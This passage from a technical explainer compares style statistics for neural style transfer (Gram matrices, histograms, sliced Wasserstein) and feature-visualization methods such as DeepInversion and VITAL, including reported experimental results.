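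A more compact option is to match each channel's mean and standard deviation. For a layer with 512 channels, this takes 1,024 numbers instead of the 131,328 distinct entries in the Gram matrix. Li and colleagues tested it as a style loss and found the results reasonable. Adaptive instance normalisation, a fast method for style transfer, uses the same two statistics. These statistics distinguish (2, 2, 2, 2) from (4, 0, 0, 0), but they do not capture the shape of a distribution. The activations (1, 1, 3, 3) and roughly (0.59, 2, 2, 3.41) both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, although the first set has two distinct levels and the second is clustered around the mean.

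Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, added statistics of higher order, which describe properties such as how lopsided a distribution is. Risser and colleagues instead matched each channel's whole histogram, a count of how many activations fall into each range of values. Subtracting one histogram from another gives no useful gradient, since a small change in an activation usually leaves it in the same range. At each step, their program therefore does the following for every channel:

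1. Compute the histograms of the generated image and the painting.
2. Remap the generated image's activations so that their histogram matches the painting's, keeping their order.
3. Treat the remapped values as fixed targets and add the squared distance to them to the loss.

They kept the Gram loss as well, because the histogram loss alone made brightness more stable but could break up small structures. They applied the histogram loss in only two layers of VGG-19, relu1_1 and relu4_1, and added a small total variation penalty. Their method needed about 700 iterations, while they ran the original for 1,000. On an ordinary processor, it took 45.7% of the original's running time, but it also worked from coarse to fine over three image sizes, so we can infer little from the saving about how long the histogram loss itself takes to compute.

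Exact sort-matching needs no bins. It pairs the largest activation in a channel with the largest in the painting's version of that channel, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed it for style transfer in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the same procedure to train classifiers that work on data from new sources. It argues that sorting each dimension captures many orders of statistics at once, while matching a full distribution is unreliable when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Style transfer can have this problem in deep layers, since the last convolutional layers of VGG-19 have 512 channels but only 196 positions for a 224-by-224-pixel image.

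Sorting channels separately ignores the relations between them. In the two-channel example, reordering the second channel leaves both sorted lists unchanged, so the sort-matching loss between the original and reordered versions is zero, while the Gram loss is not. Neither statistic is strictly better.

Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, combined sorting with mixtures of channels. Their program picks a random direction V of length 1, computes the dot product of V with the activation vector at every position, and sorts the results. The loss is the average over many directions of

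(1/M) · ‖sort(f_1 · V, …, f_M · V) − sort(s_1 · V, …, s_M · V)‖²

The sorted projections onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 are 0, 1, 1 and 4 for the example's reference image and 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the reordered image, all divided by √2. The mean squared difference is 0.25, so this direction detects the change that separate sorting missed.

If the average difference over all directions is zero, the two distributions are identical. A program can try only a limited number of directions, so Heitz and colleagues use as many as the layer has channels and draw new ones at each step. Using fewer directions reduces the computation per step but makes the gradient noisier. With as many directions as channels, the loss takes 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation as the Gram loss.

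In one set of tests, lowering the sliced Wasserstein loss also lowered the Gram loss, but the reverse did not hold. Textures made with the sliced Wasserstein loss were uniformly sharp, while those made with the Gram loss had uneven contrast. Only example images supported this visual comparison.

Even a complete match of the distributions does not capture layout. A checkerboard and a random arrangement of the same black and white squares can have identical distributions of activations in a layer. To control layout, Heitz and colleagues add a label for each position as an extra channel, with values larger than any activation. Sorting then groups the positions by label, and the labels cancel when the program subtracts the sorted lists. This matches each labelled region separately. Texture quality had suffered when Gatys and colleagues added region masks as extra channels in a Gram matrix.

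| Style statistic | What it matches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix | The average product of every pair of channels | The split between mean and variance | One pass over the positions |
| Means and standard deviations | Two numbers per channel | The shape of each distribution and all relations between channels | Lower than the Gram matrix |
| Histograms plus Gram matrix | Each channel's distribution and the average products | More complex relations between channels | An extra remapping per channel, with bins and weights to tune |
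| Exact sort-matching | Each channel's distribution | All relations between channels | One sort per channel |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The joint distribution of all channels | Layout | 1.7 to 2.8 times the Gram loss |

A more complete match does not necessarily make a better style transfer. Huang and Gupta used the full Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. They estimated it by training a small network for each style layer, which takes more computation than the simpler statistics. In a survey with 160 responses on five pairs of images, 36.9% preferred their results and 19.4% preferred those of the original method. However, when they included the deeper layers, the method began to copy objects from the painting, and with all five layers it nearly recreated the painting's overall structure, so for some pairs they had to use only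 the first three or four.

If style is defined as the distribution of a layer's activations, then in deep layers it includes information about whole objects, because each unit there responds to a large part of the image. The Gram matrix captures only part of this distribution, which may sometimes help by leaving the image free to differ from the painting.

### Why VGG worked better than other networks

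Every statistic in the table depends on the network that supplies the activations. For years, that network was almost always VGG. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet classify photographs more accurately than VGG but gave clearly worse results in style transfer.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* offers several hypotheses for why style transfer works better with VGG than with other networks. VGG is very large, so it may retain information that other networks discard because it doesn't help with classification. Other networks may also lose spatial detail by shrinking their feature maps more aggressively. The article tentatively favours a third explanation, that the checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks could make the image harder to optimise.

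The article tested whether optimisation was the obstacle by keeping the style transfer objective and replacing the pixels with scaled Fourier coefficients. A network that had not produced appealing pictures then produced them. This suggests that its activations already contained usable information about style, but optimising pixels had failed to exploit it. The evidence is example images without measurements, and the program also applied random transformations, which may account for part of the improvement.

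*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) describes experiments from 2019 in which Nakano, and separately Engstrom and colleagues, trained a ResNet on adversarial examples and got significantly better stylised images. A plausible reason is that such a network responds less to faint noise, so the optimisation has to make visible changes to reduce the loss.

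A VGG with random weights transfers style about as well as a trained one. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that VGG's advantage lies in its architecture. The result shows that VGG does not need robust training, but such training could still help a ResNet overcome a weakness of its own.

Wang and colleagues looked for that weakness by changing ResNet-50 one component at a time. Removing its residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, greatly improved the results. Smaller filters, simpler blocks and max pooling brought the network even closer to VGG. When they put residual connections back into this modified network, the improvement disappeared.

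They also measured the activations in networks with random weights, using ten style images. In networks with residual connections, the largest activations grew with depth until a few channels dominated the layer. Each block computes ReLU(x + R(x)), where x is the output of the previous block and R(x) is what the block adds. Since x is never negative, a large activation stays large unless R(x) cancels it.

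Peaks in the activations distort the style loss. If one channel's activations are ten times as large as another's, its diagonal Gram entry is 100 times as large. The same percentage error then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared loss. The optimisation therefore mostly matches a few patterns in the painting. Gatys and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem by rescaling the channels of VGG-19 to the same average activation.

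Wang and colleagues' remedy is to apply a softmax to all the activations in a layer before computing the losses, without changing the network. They found that this suppresses the peaks. They then showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more like the painting. The table gives the share who chose the version with the softmax.

| Trained network with softmax | Preferred to the same network without it | Preferred to standard VGG-19 |
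|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 62.7% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 51.7% |

The experiment on residual connections is the most direct evidence about the cause, but it is not conclusive. Inception-v3 also performed poorly, although its modules join parallel branches instead of adding their input to their output. Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying all the activations by a constant below 0.1 worked as well, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation because it leaves the peaks exactly as dominant as before. However, a constant of 0.1 reduces the content loss by a factor of 100 and the style loss by a factor of 10,000, so some of the improvement may come from a different balance between the losses. The survey included no question about how well the images preserved the photograph.

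*Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) extends the approach to other smoothing functions on ResNet, with VGG-19 as the baseline. Together, the results suggest that ordinary classifiers contain enough information for style transfer, but that the loss and parameterisation often need to suit the network.

### Tests against human texture perception

People's choices between two stylised pictures are only indirect evidence about the style statistics. Two studies from 2026 compared networks' representations of textures with human judgements.

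*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Gram matrices group textures as people do. It uses 5,640 photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset, which people had sorted into 47 classes of 120 images, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "scaly". It tests 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception-v3, two versions of VGG, three of DenseNet and five of ResNet.

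For five layers of each network, the researchers computed every image's Gram matrix and the distance between every pair of matrices. A clustering algorithm then divided the images into 47 groups without using the labels. They scored the groups by mutual information, which measures how much an image's group reveals about its human label. A perfect match between groups and labels would score about 5.5 bits.

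The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly half the maximum. This is as much information as you would get by dividing the classes perfectly into six or seven equal sets. Scores rose with depth in most networks, and the last of the five layers usually did best.

The team also compared each network's best score with its result on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition.

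| Brain-Score measure | Correlation with texture score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.130 | 0.68 |
| Neural | −0.165 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | −0.029 | 0.92 |
| Brain area V1 | −0.229 | 0.47 |
| Brain area V2 | −0.262 | 0.41 |
| Brain area V4 | −0.063 | 0.84 |
| Brain area IT | −0.104 | 0.74 |

None of the correlations is significant, so the networks that best predict the brain's responses to objects did not group textures better. With only 12 networks, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

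The clustering scored half the maximum, but the Gram matrices may contain more information than it recovered. Gatys and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the relevant entries of a Gram matrix, and with it they could recover object categories almost as well as from the full network. Clustering uses the plain distance between matrices, which counts every entry equally. The style loss uses the square of this distance, so the low score is relevant to style transfer even if a trained classifier would do better. However, most of the activations came from batch-normalisation layers, where Huang and Gupta found the Gram loss to be weak.

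In the other study, the odd-one-out test from the previous section, de Paolis and colleagues compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2 and iGPT, which generates images piece by piece. Besides the photographs and the Gatys and Portilla–Simoncelli textures, the test included a fourth version of each texture, made with Victor and Conte's method, which arranges black and white squares according to statistics of 2×2 blocks.

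Each participant completed 1,410 trials, 30 for each of the 47 classes. Each trial showed three textures, two of one version and one of another. Participants could easily tell the original, Gatys and Portilla–Simoncelli textures from the Victor–Conte patterns, but found it harder to tell the first three apart.

To compare the versions inside a network, the researchers measured their information imbalance. For each image in one version, they found the most similar other image, then checked how highly that image's counterpart ranked for similarity in the second version. Subtracting the imbalance from 1 gives a score near 1 when the two versions have the same neighbours and near 0 when they are unrelated. In CLIP, the score was at least 0.9 among the original, Gatys and Portilla–Simoncelli textures, and about 0.35 between these and the Victor–Conte patterns. In VGG-19, the highest scores were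 only about 0.1.

The researchers then correlated the imbalance for each pair of versions with people's accuracy at telling that pair apart.

| Network | Correlation with human accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| DINOv2 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| iGPT | 0.94 | 0.006 |

Four versions make only six pairs, so each correlation is computed from six points. Three of these pairs include the easily recognised Victor–Conte patterns, and a network can achieve a high correlation largely by separating those patterns from the rest. With so few points, the gap between 0.66 and 0.96 could also be due to chance.

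The comparison may also have disadvantaged VGG-19. The researchers averaged the transformers' activations over all positions but do not describe doing so for VGG-19. If its activations kept their positions, any synthetic texture would look unrelated to the original simply because the synthesis had rearranged the patterns. The Gatys textures were optimised to match the originals' Gram matrices in VGG-19, so the two would probably have looked very similar if the researchers had compared Gram matrices. The study is therefore evidence about VGG-19's activations, not about the statistics that style transfer computes from them.

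Neither study tested paintings, and texture is only part of what people mean by style. Even for texture, the distances that the Gram loss minimises agree only partly with human categories. In these methods, "style" is best read as a technical term for the distribution of a chosen network's activations. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, warn that the pretrained network, often VGG, implicitly sets a division between style and content that can be fragile outside art. For weather photographs, where the important information is in the fog and rain streaks, they trained a separate part of the network to represent appearance.

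## Combining the two in one objective

Because feature visualization and style transfer share one procedure, a program can simply add their objectives together. The resulting image should activate a chosen unit and also resemble reference images in layout, style or both. If s(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the program maximises

J(x) = g · s(x) − α L_content(x) − β L_style(x) − λ R(x)

L_content and L_style are the style transfer losses, measured against a photograph and a painting respectively, and R is a regulariser such as total variation. Setting g to 0 removes the activation reward and gives ordinary style transfer. Setting α and β to 0 removes the two losses and leaves the activation reward minus a weighted regulariser, a form that *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* still uses for feature visualization.

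The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each term's contribution can be read off separately. Suppose all the terms except the regulariser use the same layer. For a positive activation F_ij of channel i at position j, the derivative is

∂J/∂F_ij = g · ∂s/∂F_ij − α(F_ij − P_ij) − β/(N²M²) · Σ_m (G_im − A_im) F_mj

The first term strengthens whatever the unit responds to and does not depend on the references. The second pulls each activation towards the photograph's value at the same position. The third shifts the mix of channels towards the painting's, regardless of where in the image those channels are active. When the terms use different layers, backpropagation adds their gradients on the way to the pixels.

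If an image matched both references exactly, the second and third parts would be zero but the first usually would not. So a perfect match is almost never the best image under the joint objective.

### Why the activation reward overshoots

A single activation a with a target t is enough to show the problem. The objective is

J(a) = g · a − ½(a − t)²

The derivative of the combined objective with respect to the activation a is g − (a − t), where t is the target and g is the reward. It is zero at a = t + g, so any reward, however small, moves the best activation past the target. Multiplying the matching loss by a weight w changes the overshoot to g/w, which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. For the unit with four pixels, a target of 2 and a reward of g = 1, the same steps as before give activations of 1.0, 2.2, 2.68, 2.87 and 2.95, which approach 3 instead of 2.

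The same calculation works for a whole layer. If s is a weighted sum of the layer's activations with weights v, completing the square gives

g · (v · F) − (α/2)‖F − P‖² = −(α/2)‖F − (P + (g/α)v)‖² + constant

Rewarding a direction while matching a photograph is therefore the same as matching the photograph's activations plus g/α times the direction. There may be no image that produces exactly those activations, in which case the program returns the image with the closest activations it can find.

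The Gram loss behaves differently because it compares squared activations. If a layer has one channel with the same activation a everywhere, its style loss is ¼(a² − t²)², and the best activation satisfies a(a² − t²) = g.

| Reward g | Squared loss, target 2 | Gram loss, target 2 | Squared loss, target 0 | Gram loss, target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 2.001 | 0.01 | 0.215 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.012 | 0.1 | 0.464 |
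| 1 | 3 | 2.115 | 1 | 1 |

The Gram loss holds a channel close to its target if the channel is strongly active in the painting. If the channel is inactive in the painting, a reward of only 0.01 raises it to 0.215. Patterns foreign to the painting can therefore appear with little increase in the Gram loss. In a real layer, the loss penalises these patterns more than in this example, because the Gram entries that pair the channel with others also grow if those channels are active in the same places.

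Asking for a stronger activation necessarily involves some overshoot. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all image distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to the distribution p(x) of natural images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to p(x) · exp(g · s(x)) for some g. If the activation follows a bell curve with mean t and variance 1 in natural images, this formula moves the mean to t + g, the same value as before.

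However, optimisation returns only the most probable image, which Zhou and colleagues point out can be very unlike a typical one. For example, the most probable list of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard bell curve is all zeros, but a typical list has a norm of about 32. Choosing g well controls the average activation but does not make the optimised image typical.

### Setting and checking the weights

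Settings rarely carry over from one image or network to another. Even without an activation reward, Risser and colleagues found that the original style transfer method often needed careful tuning for each image. The algebra above suggests a procedure:

1. Average each loss over its entries, so that the weights do not depend on the size of the image.
2. Compute the pixel gradient of each term separately during the early steps and compare their lengths. The values of the losses are on unrelated scales and say little about the balance.
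3. Record the unit's activation for the photographs that activate it most strongly, and raise g until the optimised image reaches that range.
4. Repeat the run with g = 0 and the same starting noise. Anything that appears in both pictures does not depend on the activation reward.
5. Repeat it with different references for the same unit, and show the results to a network that took no part in the optimisation.

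The second step works only early in the run. At the end, the gradients of the terms cancel for any choice of weights, so balanced gradients at that point are not evidence that the weights are good.

Zhou and colleagues did something like the third step before comparing methods. They tuned each method to roughly match the activation of the four most strongly activating ImageNet photographs. Without such a limit, activations can far exceed the natural range. Bladon and Bent produced face images that activated the target far more than a photograph did, and they interpret these images as adversarial super-stimuli rather than typical examples.

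A program can also cap the reward at a chosen level m by replacing s with min(s, m). In the one-dimensional case, with m above t, the best activation is then the smaller of t + g and m. Using the logarithm of a class probability has a similar but more gradual effect, because its gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

### Exaggerating what a unit detects in a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) combines an activation reward with a content term. The program starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

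s(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

Here f gives the activations of a chosen layer and τ is a random crop with added noise, which the program applies identically to both images. The program averages the objective over 16 such transformations at every step and optimises Fourier coefficients.

The distance in this formula is not squared, which changes how the two terms balance. In one dimension, g · a − λ|a − t| is highest at t if g is less than λ, and grows without limit if g is greater. In a deep network the unit's gradient changes as the image changes, so the image can move away from the photograph until the gradient falls to λ. This fits the article's examples, in which a large λ leaves the photograph almost unchanged and λ = 0 lets the image move far from it.

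The result also depends on the layer where the distance is measured. Measuring it in pixels produced faint patterns across the whole image, and measuring it in a very deep layer let new objects appear everywhere. Earlier layers of GoogLeNet gave the intended result, in which details that already activated the unit became more pronounced.

The article tested different values of λ by correlating each image's activations inside the network with those of natural photographs of the same class. Intermediate values gave the highest correlations, which exceeded the average correlation among the photographs. This suggests that the images were unusually typical of their class, but not necessarily natural.

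How much a photograph changes does not reliably show whether the network detected the target feature in it. The optimisation substantially altered a picture of an iguana even when the target was "school bus", one of the classes the picture suppressed most, and the network had detected nothing like a bus. A photograph that already activates the unit as much as possible would hardly change. The article therefore overlays a map of the regions that contributed to the original activation. The map is scaled against many other images so that a photograph without the feature can come out blank.

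### Gram matrices that push images apart

Style statistics can also make images differ from one another. To show several sides of one unit, *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

G_a is the Gram matrix of image a, and vec flattens it into a vector. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices. The program maximises C along with the activation each image produces.

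In the earlier example with two channels, the reference and the version with its second channel reordered have a similarity of 66/√(82 × 58), or about 0.96. If both channels move together to new positions, the similarity stays at 1. Shifting a pattern therefore does not lower the similarity, and neither does scaling up all the activations. To lower it, the images must contain different combinations of features.

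The term produced four different curvy patterns for unit 97 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet. It produced several kinds of ball for unit 9 in mixed5a, which had looked like a detector for only one kind. It also revealed the fur texture and the mixture of cats, foxes and cars described earlier.

But it can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. This is unsurprising, since C rewards any difference between the images, including differences that don't affect the unit's activation. Removing a suspicious detail and measuring the activation again would show whether the unit responds to it.

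The differences produced by the diversity term may also be unnatural. *Feature Visualization* notes that one might want footballs clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, which the term does not ensure. Wei and colleagues group dataset images by their activations, then optimise towards the centre of each group. This can separate the types of ball more naturally, but it may be less helpful for predicting what the network does with different data.

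### DeepInversion and stored statistics

A trained network may already contain the statistics that an image should match. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which stores a running mean and variance for each channel during training. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, which uses these numbers to make images of a class without any photographs. Starting from noise, it minimises

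−log P_y(x) + α_tv TV(x) + α_2‖x‖ + α_f Σ_l (‖μ_l(x) − μ̂_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − σ̂²_l‖)

The first term rewards a high probability of class y. In the last term, μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances of the channels in layer l, and the hats mark their stored values.

The program computes these statistics over a batch of images, which matters because the stored values describe the whole training set rather than one class. If a tenth of the training photographs show birds, and a channel has an average activation of 2 for birds and 0 for everything else, the stored mean is 0.2. A batch of ten images with one bird can match that mean, but a single image of a bird could match it only by suppressing the channel.

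The images were meant to train a second network, called the student, when the original photographs are unavailable. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a student trained on images made with only the class reward and the pixel penalties reached 30.0% accuracy. Adding the stored statistics raised this to 91.4%, and adding a term that rewards images on which the two networks disagree raised it to 93.3%. The original network reached 95.4%.

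On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues optimised images for ResNet-50 and tested them on four other networks. Those networks correctly classified between 80.1% and 94.4% of the DeepInversion images, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% of the images made without the statistics term. ResNet-50 itself classified 100% of both sets correctly, so a network's accuracy on images optimised for it is a very weak test of their quality.

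Yin and colleagues set the weight α_f to 0.01 for ImageNet and to values from 1 to 100 for CIFAR-10, where they searched for the settings that gave the most accurate student. That criterion is sensible for training data, but the same weights may not give the most informative pictures of a unit.

Making 215,000 images took 2,800 hours on one graphics processor, or about 47 seconds per image. Starting at low resolution cut the time by a factor of 10.7. The images tended to have similar colours and backgrounds. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may keep only simplified backgrounds, such as green for grass, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise may limit the variety.

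### Style from brushstrokes

Another way to avoid balancing a style loss is to restrict the image to one style. Nakano (2019), in *Neural Painters*, trained a network to imitate a painting program. The network takes a brushstroke's pressure, size, colour and curve as inputs and outputs a picture of the stroke. It is differentiable, so gradients can pass from a vision network through the canvas to the strokes.

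Nakano used these strokes to maximise ImageNet class scores, usually in several networks at once so that the quirks of any one network mattered less. He also matched the content representation of a photograph without a style loss, which he called intrinsic style transfer. The strokes make the image look like a painting, and limiting them to shades of grey gives a different look. In the joint objective, β is zero and the stroke parameterisation replaces the style term. The activation reward can only produce images that the strokes can draw, though it can arrange the strokes in ways no painter would.

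The imitation can introduce errors. One version of Nakano's network smudged the texture of large strokes, while another, trained against a second network that was trained to distinguish its strokes from real ones, produced rougher, more realistic strokes. When the real program allowed only certain brush sizes, the optimisation could use a size in between, so the painting changed when Nakano transferred it back. He judged the results from example pictures.

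Strokes can be used together with a style loss. In *Rethinking Style Transfer*, Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues (2021) kept both the content loss and the Gram loss, and optimised the position, colour, width and shape of thousands of strokes. The gradient can then move a whole stroke across the canvas, whereas in pixel optimisation it can only darken one area and brighten another.

A network trained to recognise artists assigned 58.8% of the brushstroke method's pictures to the intended artist, compared with 38.9% for the method of Gatys and colleagues and 68.7% for real paintings. Ten people shown small crops mistook 26.8% of those from the brushstroke method for real paintings, compared with 13.9% of those from the Gatys method. The brushstroke method ends with ordinary pixel-based style transfer, which blends the strokes and adds texture, so the strokes may not account for all of the improvement.

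### VITAL replaces maximisation with matching

The overshoot disappears if the activation reward does. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, visualise a unit by making an image whose activations follow the same distribution as those of reference images, with no reward for activating the unit. The program works as follows:

1. Choose the reference images, usually 50. For a class, these are random training photographs of it. For a unit inside the network, they are the cropped patches of photographs that activate it most, with no more than one patch from each photograph.
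2. Run the references through the network, sort each channel's activations in several layers, and average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Start from a random image, and sort-match its activations to these averages in each layer.
4. Add small penalties for total variation and large pixel values, and update the pixels with Adam, shifting the image slightly at each step.

This discourages repetition, as a small example shows. If two references have sorted activations (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 4, 4) in some channel, their average is (0, 0, 2, 4). An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, with activations (4, 4, 4, 4), has a mean squared difference of 9 from this target, but it would score highest under a channel objective. Averaging also has a drawback, since the target includes an activation of 2 that appears in neither reference.

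Matching activations alone would copy anything the references share. If a unit detects birds' beaks and most of its patches also show grass, the image would contain grass. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance before matching. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit's activation, dividing it among the activations that contributed to it. A channel that responds strongly to the grass but has a relevance of 0 for the beak unit contributes nothing to the target.

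The method still has weights to set. For class images, most of the matched blocks have a weight of 1, but the last block has a weight of 100 for DenseNet121 and 0.1 for one of the vision transformers. Matching only early layers of ResNet50 reproduced colours and textures, while matching only deep layers gave more of the object's shape and more fine noise. This is similar to the division between style and content layers.

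Zhou and colleagues list VITAL under activation maximisation, although it does not maximise an activation. Like the methods in that group, it returns a single optimised image whose smoothness comes partly from a penalty.

### How well VITAL works

Görgün and colleagues made three images of every ImageNet class for each of five networks. They used a CLIP model to compare each image with text descriptions of all 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of images for which the correct class ranked first. The photographs are ones the network itself had classified correctly. DeepInversion has no entry for three of the networks, and Görgün and colleagues note that it does not work with vision transformers.

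| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | – | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | – | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | – | 56.0% | 65.8% |

VITAL's lead is large on every network, and on ViT-L-16 CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than photographs. A fifth method, Plug-In Inversion, came closer on ViT-L-32 with 38.5%. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL, measured with each network's own activations, on both networks where it has an entry, with 36 against 59 for ResNet50 and 0.20 against 0.27 for DenseNet121. DeepInversion's results depend heavily on batch size, as the bird channel example would suggest. When it optimised one image at a time instead of 64, its FID for ResNet50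 rose to 124 and CLIP recognised only 4.7% of its images.

The networks also classified their own VITAL images correctly between 89.6% and nearly 100% of the time, and DeepInversion reached 100% on both of its networks. MACO images were classified correctly 9.2% to 66.1% of the time, although MACO maximises the class score directly. In tests by Fel and colleagues, MACO images generally scored higher than this, even with classifiers that had not been used to make them. The networks and settings differed, but the gap suggests that MACO did not perform at its best in this comparison.

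A test on 90 units inside ResNet50 raises the same doubt. Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's activation for the synthetic images with its activation for the 50 photographs that activate it most. VITAL images scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 means the two sets activate the unit about equally. MACO scored 0.26, so its images usually activated the unit less than the photographs did. MACO maximises activation, and optimised images elsewhere have far exceeded natural activations, so its low score points to a problem with the optimisation or the settings.

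The main study with people had 58 participants and three parts:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well images of ten classes fitted the class name. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.
- They rated how well images for ten inner units fitted photographs that activate those units. VITAL again received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO.
- They described images in their own words, without being told the class. A language model measured how close each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the others'.

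The second part favours VITAL because it builds its images to resemble strongly activating photographs. The third part is more convincing because participants had no label or photograph to compare the images with, although it covered only classes.

In a second study, 42 people answered questions in the format that Fel and colleagues had used. For class units, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. For inner units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. The methods differed much less here than in the ratings, which suggests that people can learn something useful from pictures they find ugly or confusing.

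A class image takes about 40 seconds, including the reference statistics, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. Images of inner units take two to three minutes because of the relevance calculation.

VITAL does worst on complicated scenes, such as "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner". Matching distributions discards positions, which Görgün and colleagues blame for the distorted structure in the images of a Persian cat and a husky. On ViT-L-32, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animal. Participants were less confident about inner units than about classes.

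### What the reference images contribute

For classes, the main version of VITAL uses no relevance weights, so the class unit does not appear in the loss. The program compares images by their features in the network, but the labels on the reference photographs determine what the picture shows. Two class units with the same reference photographs would have the same objective. High accuracy is also expected, because the network will probably label an image "goose" if its activations resemble those of goose photographs up to the last block.

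Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by adding photographs from other classes to the reference set for ResNet50.

| Reference images | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from the class | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| With 5 from other classes | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| With 10 from other classes | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| With 20 from other classes | 99.9% | 47.3% |

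They read this as stability, since even the last row is far above MACO's 12.9%. The result is also evidence that the picture can change considerably while the unit stays the same, and that the network's own accuracy does not reveal the change. When references were chosen at random from all classes, the images became incoherent.

The number of reference photographs had less effect. With five per class, CLIP recognised 57.6% of the images, and the rate levelled off at around 50 per class. With photographs from the test set, which the network had not seen in training, CLIP recognised 61.6%.

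Relevance weights bring the unit back into the objective. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. They describe this as a trade-off between making the picture easy for people to interpret and making it faithful to how the network decides. The high scores in the tables for classes come from the version that favours easy interpretation.

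Using reference images also gives up part of the original reason for optimisation, which was to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. *Feature Visualization* places methods on a scale from no regularisation, which gives adversarial examples, to searching a dataset, which gives real images with misleading correlations. VITAL is near the dataset end. The usual objection to learned image generators is that their contribution is hard to separate from the network's, and this applies to reference images too. Relevance weights can address this problem only to the extent that the relevance scores are correct.

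References help with units that respond to several unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues grouped the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and made one picture per group. For a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, this gave a separate picture of each, whereas MACO had given a single mixed image. However, this method can find only the things that appear in the dataset, while the diversity term doesn't need examples of them.

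A direct control for any of these pictures would be to keep the references fixed and compute the relevance weights for a different unit. If the picture hardly changed, its content would come from the references rather than the unit.

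## Making style transfer fast with trained networks

The style transfer methods described so far run an optimisation from scratch for every image. In 2016, two groups instead used VGG and the original content and style losses to train a second network that stylises a photograph in a single pass.

If f_W is the second network and W its weights, training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over many photographs x, of

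α L_content(f_W(x), x) + β L_style(f_W(x), painting)

VGG stays fixed. The gradient still passes through it to the pixels of the output image, then continues into f_W, where it changes the weights instead of the pixels. After training, the program no longer needs VGG or the losses.

### One network for each style

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, used a residual network that shrinks the photograph, processes it and enlarges the result. They trained it on 80,000 photographs, each 256 pixels square, for 40,000 steps of four photographs each. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor. Each new style painting needs its own network.

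The trained network stylised a photograph of that size in 0.015 seconds, while 500 steps of optimisation took 15.86 seconds, about 1,060 times as long. However, 500 steps also reach a lower loss than the network does. On 50 photographs in the style of Picasso's *The Muse*, the network's loss was about the same as that of optimisation after 50 to 100 steps. Since 100 steps take 3.17 seconds, the network is only 100 to 200 times as fast for an equal loss. Training the network takes four hours, so it saves time overall only after several thousand photographs.

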